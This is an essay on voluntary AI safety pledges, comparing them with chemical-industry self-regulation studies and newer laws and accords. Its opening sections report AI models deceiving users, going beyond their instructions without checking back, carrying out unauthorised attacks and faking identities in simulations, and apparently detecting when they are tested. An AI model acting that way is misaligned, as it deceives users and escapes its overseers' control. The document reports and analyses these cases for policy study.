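On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against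 unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1, a finished product, shortly before its annual developer conference, which is strong evidence that a company's own standards can stop a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubts that the announcement was a way of making the technology sound powerful, as he expects some people to claim, partly because investors had been responding badly to safety concerns.

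The decision depended on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain's explanation was based on the model's behavior, not on features or other internal evidence, and the problem was not that outsiders could jailbreak the model. The decision therefore shows that safety testing can affect a release, but interpretability and robustness against misuse, the two subjects of the research clause, contributed little to it.

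OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the highest level of cyber capability, but shelved its successor for behaving badly. One possible reason is that a company can add classifiers and account checks around a capable model, whereas deception and disregard for instructions would also affect ordinary customers. A classifier that blocks questions about hacking would not stop a model from misleading a user about a spreadsheet.

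OpenAI's standards may still be too low. In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Jackson cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, including by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute noted that Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do in reality. Still, Astra looked better than its predecessor in one set of tests and worse than earlier models in the other, and OpenAI decided which tests to use.

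Outsiders also cannot check the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Jain called it "extremely high", which does not specify a threshold. OpenAI made the decision a week after pausing its most advanced training, amid reports that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company under less pressure might set a lower standard and reach a different decision from the same test results.

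Jackson thinks OpenAI was right but finds it "incredibly worrying" that a private company makes the decision alone. Competitors might take advantage of a delay. OpenAI also plans to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so outsiders must trust it to fix the faults. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced training run continues. Checking at this earlier stage makes sense because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. But OpenAI describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

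### Safeguards and downloadable weights

Most of the safeguards that have improved since 2023, such as classifiers and account reviews, run on the provider's servers. If the provider publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without them. The provider then cannot see what those users ask, ban an attacker or add a better classifier later.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken it with further training. Detectors that read the model's internal activity work only if whoever runs the model switches them on. A provider could publish a classifier alongside the weights, which would help a business that wanted to protect its customers but would not constrain someone who wanted to misuse the model.

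Several signatories publish weights, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and Stability AI. OpenAI joined them in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the planned open-weight model that July for more safety tests, which was the second postponement according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open-weight AI model*. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) notes his concern that nobody can retract released weights. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This is a more relevant test for downloadable weights than jailbreak attempts against the original model.

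Publishing weights is much better for interpretability. Outside researchers need access to a model's internals, and AuditBench and Gemma Scope both depend on models whose weights Meta or Google had released. A company that publishes weights can therefore advance the research clause's aim on interpretability while making its own models harder to protect against misuse. The clause gives no guidance on how to balance the two, and the right balance probably depends on what the model can do. For a model with little knowledge of weapons, the benefit to researchers may easily outweigh the risk. For one that could help a novice make a pathogen, the company would be giving up its classifiers and monitoring where they are most needed.

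## What other voluntary programmes show about deadlines, audits and law

Nobody can say with much confidence what AI companies would have done without their pledges, because few companies build advanced models and outsiders have little data on them. Voluntary programmes to cut pollution are easier to study. Since 1987, all but the smallest American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a programme, so economists can compare members with non-members. Most of this research covers Responsible Care, run by the chemical industry, and 33/50, run by the US government.

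### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

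King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.

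Suppose a plant emits 120 units when similar plants emit 100, a difference of +20. The next year it emits 110, but similar plants emit 85. The plant has cut its emissions, but the difference has grown to +25. A company therefore does better on this measure only by improving faster than its peers, which is what a pledge would have to achieve to deserve credit.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's estimates they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could have wrongly credited the programme.

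King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and membership made them look similar to cleaner companies. A threat to the industry's reputation had prompted the programme, and a trade association can repair that reputation by changing public opinion without changing what its members emit. The comparison may miss one benefit of the programme, though. Non-members began to improve faster after 1989, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to them.

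Companies choose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If those that find pollution hardest to cut are the most likely to join, members will improve slowly whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using factors that affect a company's decision to join but not pollution at a particular plant. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but wouldn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

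The published analysis covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset three to four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier version used a smaller sample and found increases of only 7% to 9% in some of its tests. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

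The same economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. A possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

### Adding outside auditors

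To make Responsible Care more credible, the chemical association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied the effect of this change using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

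The scope of the audits probably explains much of this. An early draft of the emissions study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), describes the certificate as covering management systems. A company had to show that it had processes for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but auditors did not require a particular level of emissions, so a plant with high emissions could pass if its procedures were well run.

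The share of the original Responsible Care activities covered by government rules also rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, so many of the practices were already compulsory for both members and non-members when the audits began.

Some evidence from other programmes is more favourable to audits of management systems. Two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another found no link between certification and lower emissions. This evidence doesn't show that outside audits are useless, but it gives little reason to expect much from an audit that never measures the outcome.

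### The 33/50 programme

Unlike Responsible Care, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme had common targets. Launched in 1991, it aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. These targets applied to the country as a whole, not to each company. About 1,300 companies joined, and they faced no penalty for leaving or for making no cuts. The EPA offered participants publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information.

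The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But it measured reductions from three years before the programme began, so reductions made before any company joined counted towards the target. The scorecard for the White House commitments has a similar flaw, since it gives some companies points for work they did before they signed.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies, all of which had joined the programme. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell, but the fall was not associated with whether a plant had made a commitment, and Vidovic and Khanna conclude that the reductions seem to have happened for other reasons. However, their comparison would miss the programme's effect if a company's headquarters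 responded to it by ordering every plant to cut emissions, because committed and uncommitted plants would then improve together.

*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used plant-level data but reached the opposite conclusion, that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's analysis included plants whose parent companies had never joined.

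Studies of whole companies conflict too. Innes and Sam (2008) cite one that found significant reductions due to the programme, and another in which the effect disappeared after researchers allowed for changes over time that affected all companies.

The target and deadline made the outcome easy to measure, but two decades later economists still disagree about what caused it, even with compulsory reports from thousands of plants. Adding a number and a date to the research clause would show whether companies had delivered, but would not by itself show that the pledge was the reason.

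### How far AI companies resemble these cases

The research clause resembles Responsible Care more than 33/50. The clause concerns what companies do, requires no particular result and carries no penalty. It also lets very different companies make the same claim, much as clean and dirty chemical companies could both display their membership in Responsible Care.

AI pledges are harder to assess, partly because no law requires companies to publish a yearly figure for robustness or interpretability comparable to a factory's emissions report. King and Lenox argue that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and impose sanctions. The UK AI Security Institute is informed, since its staff test the models, but it can't fine a company whose safeguards fail.

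Responsible Care attracted relatively heavy polluters, while the White House approached the most prominent AI developers, several of which already did safety research. Simply comparing signatories with other companies is therefore likely to overstate what the AI pledge achieved.

Commercial motives also differ, because cutting emissions often costs a company money without improving its product, whereas AI companies can profit from better safeguards. In this respect, improving robustness may be more like preventing accidents at a chemical plant than reducing pollution, and companies have less reason to resist a voluntary programme.

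The AI pledge has sixteen signatories, about as few as some successful programmes. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's safety. Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in a book-length study. The group was small, regulation limited competition among its members, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored its peers. The institute twice showed the regulator its findings about a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI companies, by contrast, compete intensely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

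### The Seoul deadline

Later AI pledges are more specific than the research clause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

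Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They promised to "continually invest" in their ability to do this, including the effectiveness of their safeguards, but didn't specify an amount. That promise covers much of what robustness against misuse requires, but the text doesn't mention interpretability.

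METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About a month after the deadline, the list included frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies (60%), though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

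This is fairly good evidence that a deadline can change what companies do. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and the other nine companies published theirs within ten months of it. Some may have been planning to anyway, but the timing suggests that the promise at least led them to publish sooner. The deadline had much less effect once it had passed. When METR listed the frameworks again in December 2025, the same six companies were still missing.

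Some signatories published a document but did not meet every part of the commitment. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that noticed the missing pledge on Anthropic's website, assessed the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to meet at least one component, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The pass rate is 60% if publishing a framework is enough, and 38% (6 of 16) if companies must meet every component.

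Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. They gave low scores and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since some of their criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades.

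Few companies had arranged for outsiders to check their compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and names Anthropic and Abu Dhabi-based G42 as the most notable companies to have promised outside reviews.

### Rules with penalties in Europe and California

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary but backed by binding law. The AI Act requires every provider of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories must write a safety framework, evaluate their models, report serious incidents, and make their safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaking. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a requirement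 that signatories define levels of risk that "are measurable", which goes beyond what many companies had written for themselves.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them from August 2026. The prospect of enforcement may have deterred some companies from signing the code. Meta had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

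California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to large developers whether or not they agree to it. Its central duty, as quoted by METR, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

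The words "comply with" make a company's own published promises enforceable, which neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments do. But the law lets the company decide much of what its framework says. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The penalty is also small for the largest companies. A company with annual sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion under the EU's law, about three thousand times the maximum for a single violation in California.

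### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the agreement's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies have since set dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board reviews are also scheduled for January. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has appointed an auditor on time, which is easier to check than compliance with the research clause. The quality of the audits will be harder to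 judge.

Awkwardly, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They also pay the auditors themselves. Avani Desai, who heads the audit firm Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO* (2026) and calls the gap a giant loophole. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both firms could profit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

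Responsible Care also suggests a problem that better auditors alone would not solve. The chemical industry's auditors had no duty to check emissions. If AI standards cover only internal controls, an auditor could confirm that a company has a red-teaming department, a reporting line to the board and a schedule of reviews without finding out how long an expert needs to jailbreak its model. A standard could instead require the auditor to commission that test and report the result.

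The table shows what stands behind each text and whether it covers the two subjects of the research clause.

| Text | Who checks | Penalty | Interpretability | Robustness against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No designated body | None | No | Partly, through red-teaming and effective safeguards |
| EU code (2025) | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | No specific duty to study or use it | Yes, safeguards must withstand attacks |
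| California's SB 53 (2025) | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No | Indirectly, through the company's framework |
| White House accord (2026) | Auditors the companies hire | None | Not among its main duties | Not among its main duties |

Robustness has thus begun to move from promises into enforceable rules, but interpretability has not, probably because of what regulators can test. They can hire experts to attack a safeguard and see whether it holds. No published interpretability method can reliably find a model's hidden aims, so a law requiring companies to find them would require something they don't yet know how to do.

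### Voluntary pledges and binding law

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges let companies try out practices before governments make them compulsory. Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised to write their own, and California then required large developers to publish and follow one. Lawmakers could read a dozen frameworks before deciding what to require. The chemical industry is a partial parallel, since the law came to cover most of the practices in Responsible Care, although regulators may have acted for their own reasons.

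Companies can also agree on pledges much faster than governments can pass laws, and across more countries. The signatories of the Seoul commitments included companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and the United States. But international agreement is worth less if companies outside the main group don't act on it, and all three Chinese signatories were among those without a framework in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

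Critics answer that companies make pledges to avoid regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes self-regulation as a way for an industry to avoid costly government intervention. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used the chemical association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Innes and Sam found evidence that companies joined 33/50 partly to discourage boycotts and new rules.

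Critics also expect companies to abandon a pledge when it becomes expensive. The clearest case in AI is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. The company had practical reasons, including that competitors had made no such promise, but those reasons support the critics' argument. If a promise is too expensive for one company to keep alone, a law that binds every competitor may be the only way to keep it.

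The history of AI rules so far doesn't settle whether pledges delay law. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges, and passed it after companies had made them. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The companies' published frameworks may have made a workable law possible, and they may also have led the state to require only what companies were already doing.

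The threat of regulation seems to matter more than whether a programme begins voluntarily. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government rules to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The American government has sent mixed signals about that threat. At the launch of the 2026 accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies that think the accord might become binding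 have more reason to arrange credible audits.

The case for leaving companies some freedom is stronger for interpretability than for robustness. If lawmakers had regulated interpretability in early 2024, they might have required companies to use sparse autoencoders, then the leading technique, which simpler methods later beat at several practical tasks. Lawmakers could avoid that mistake by requiring companies to disclose how much they spend on interpretability and how well their methods find planted flaws, while leaving the choice of method to researchers.
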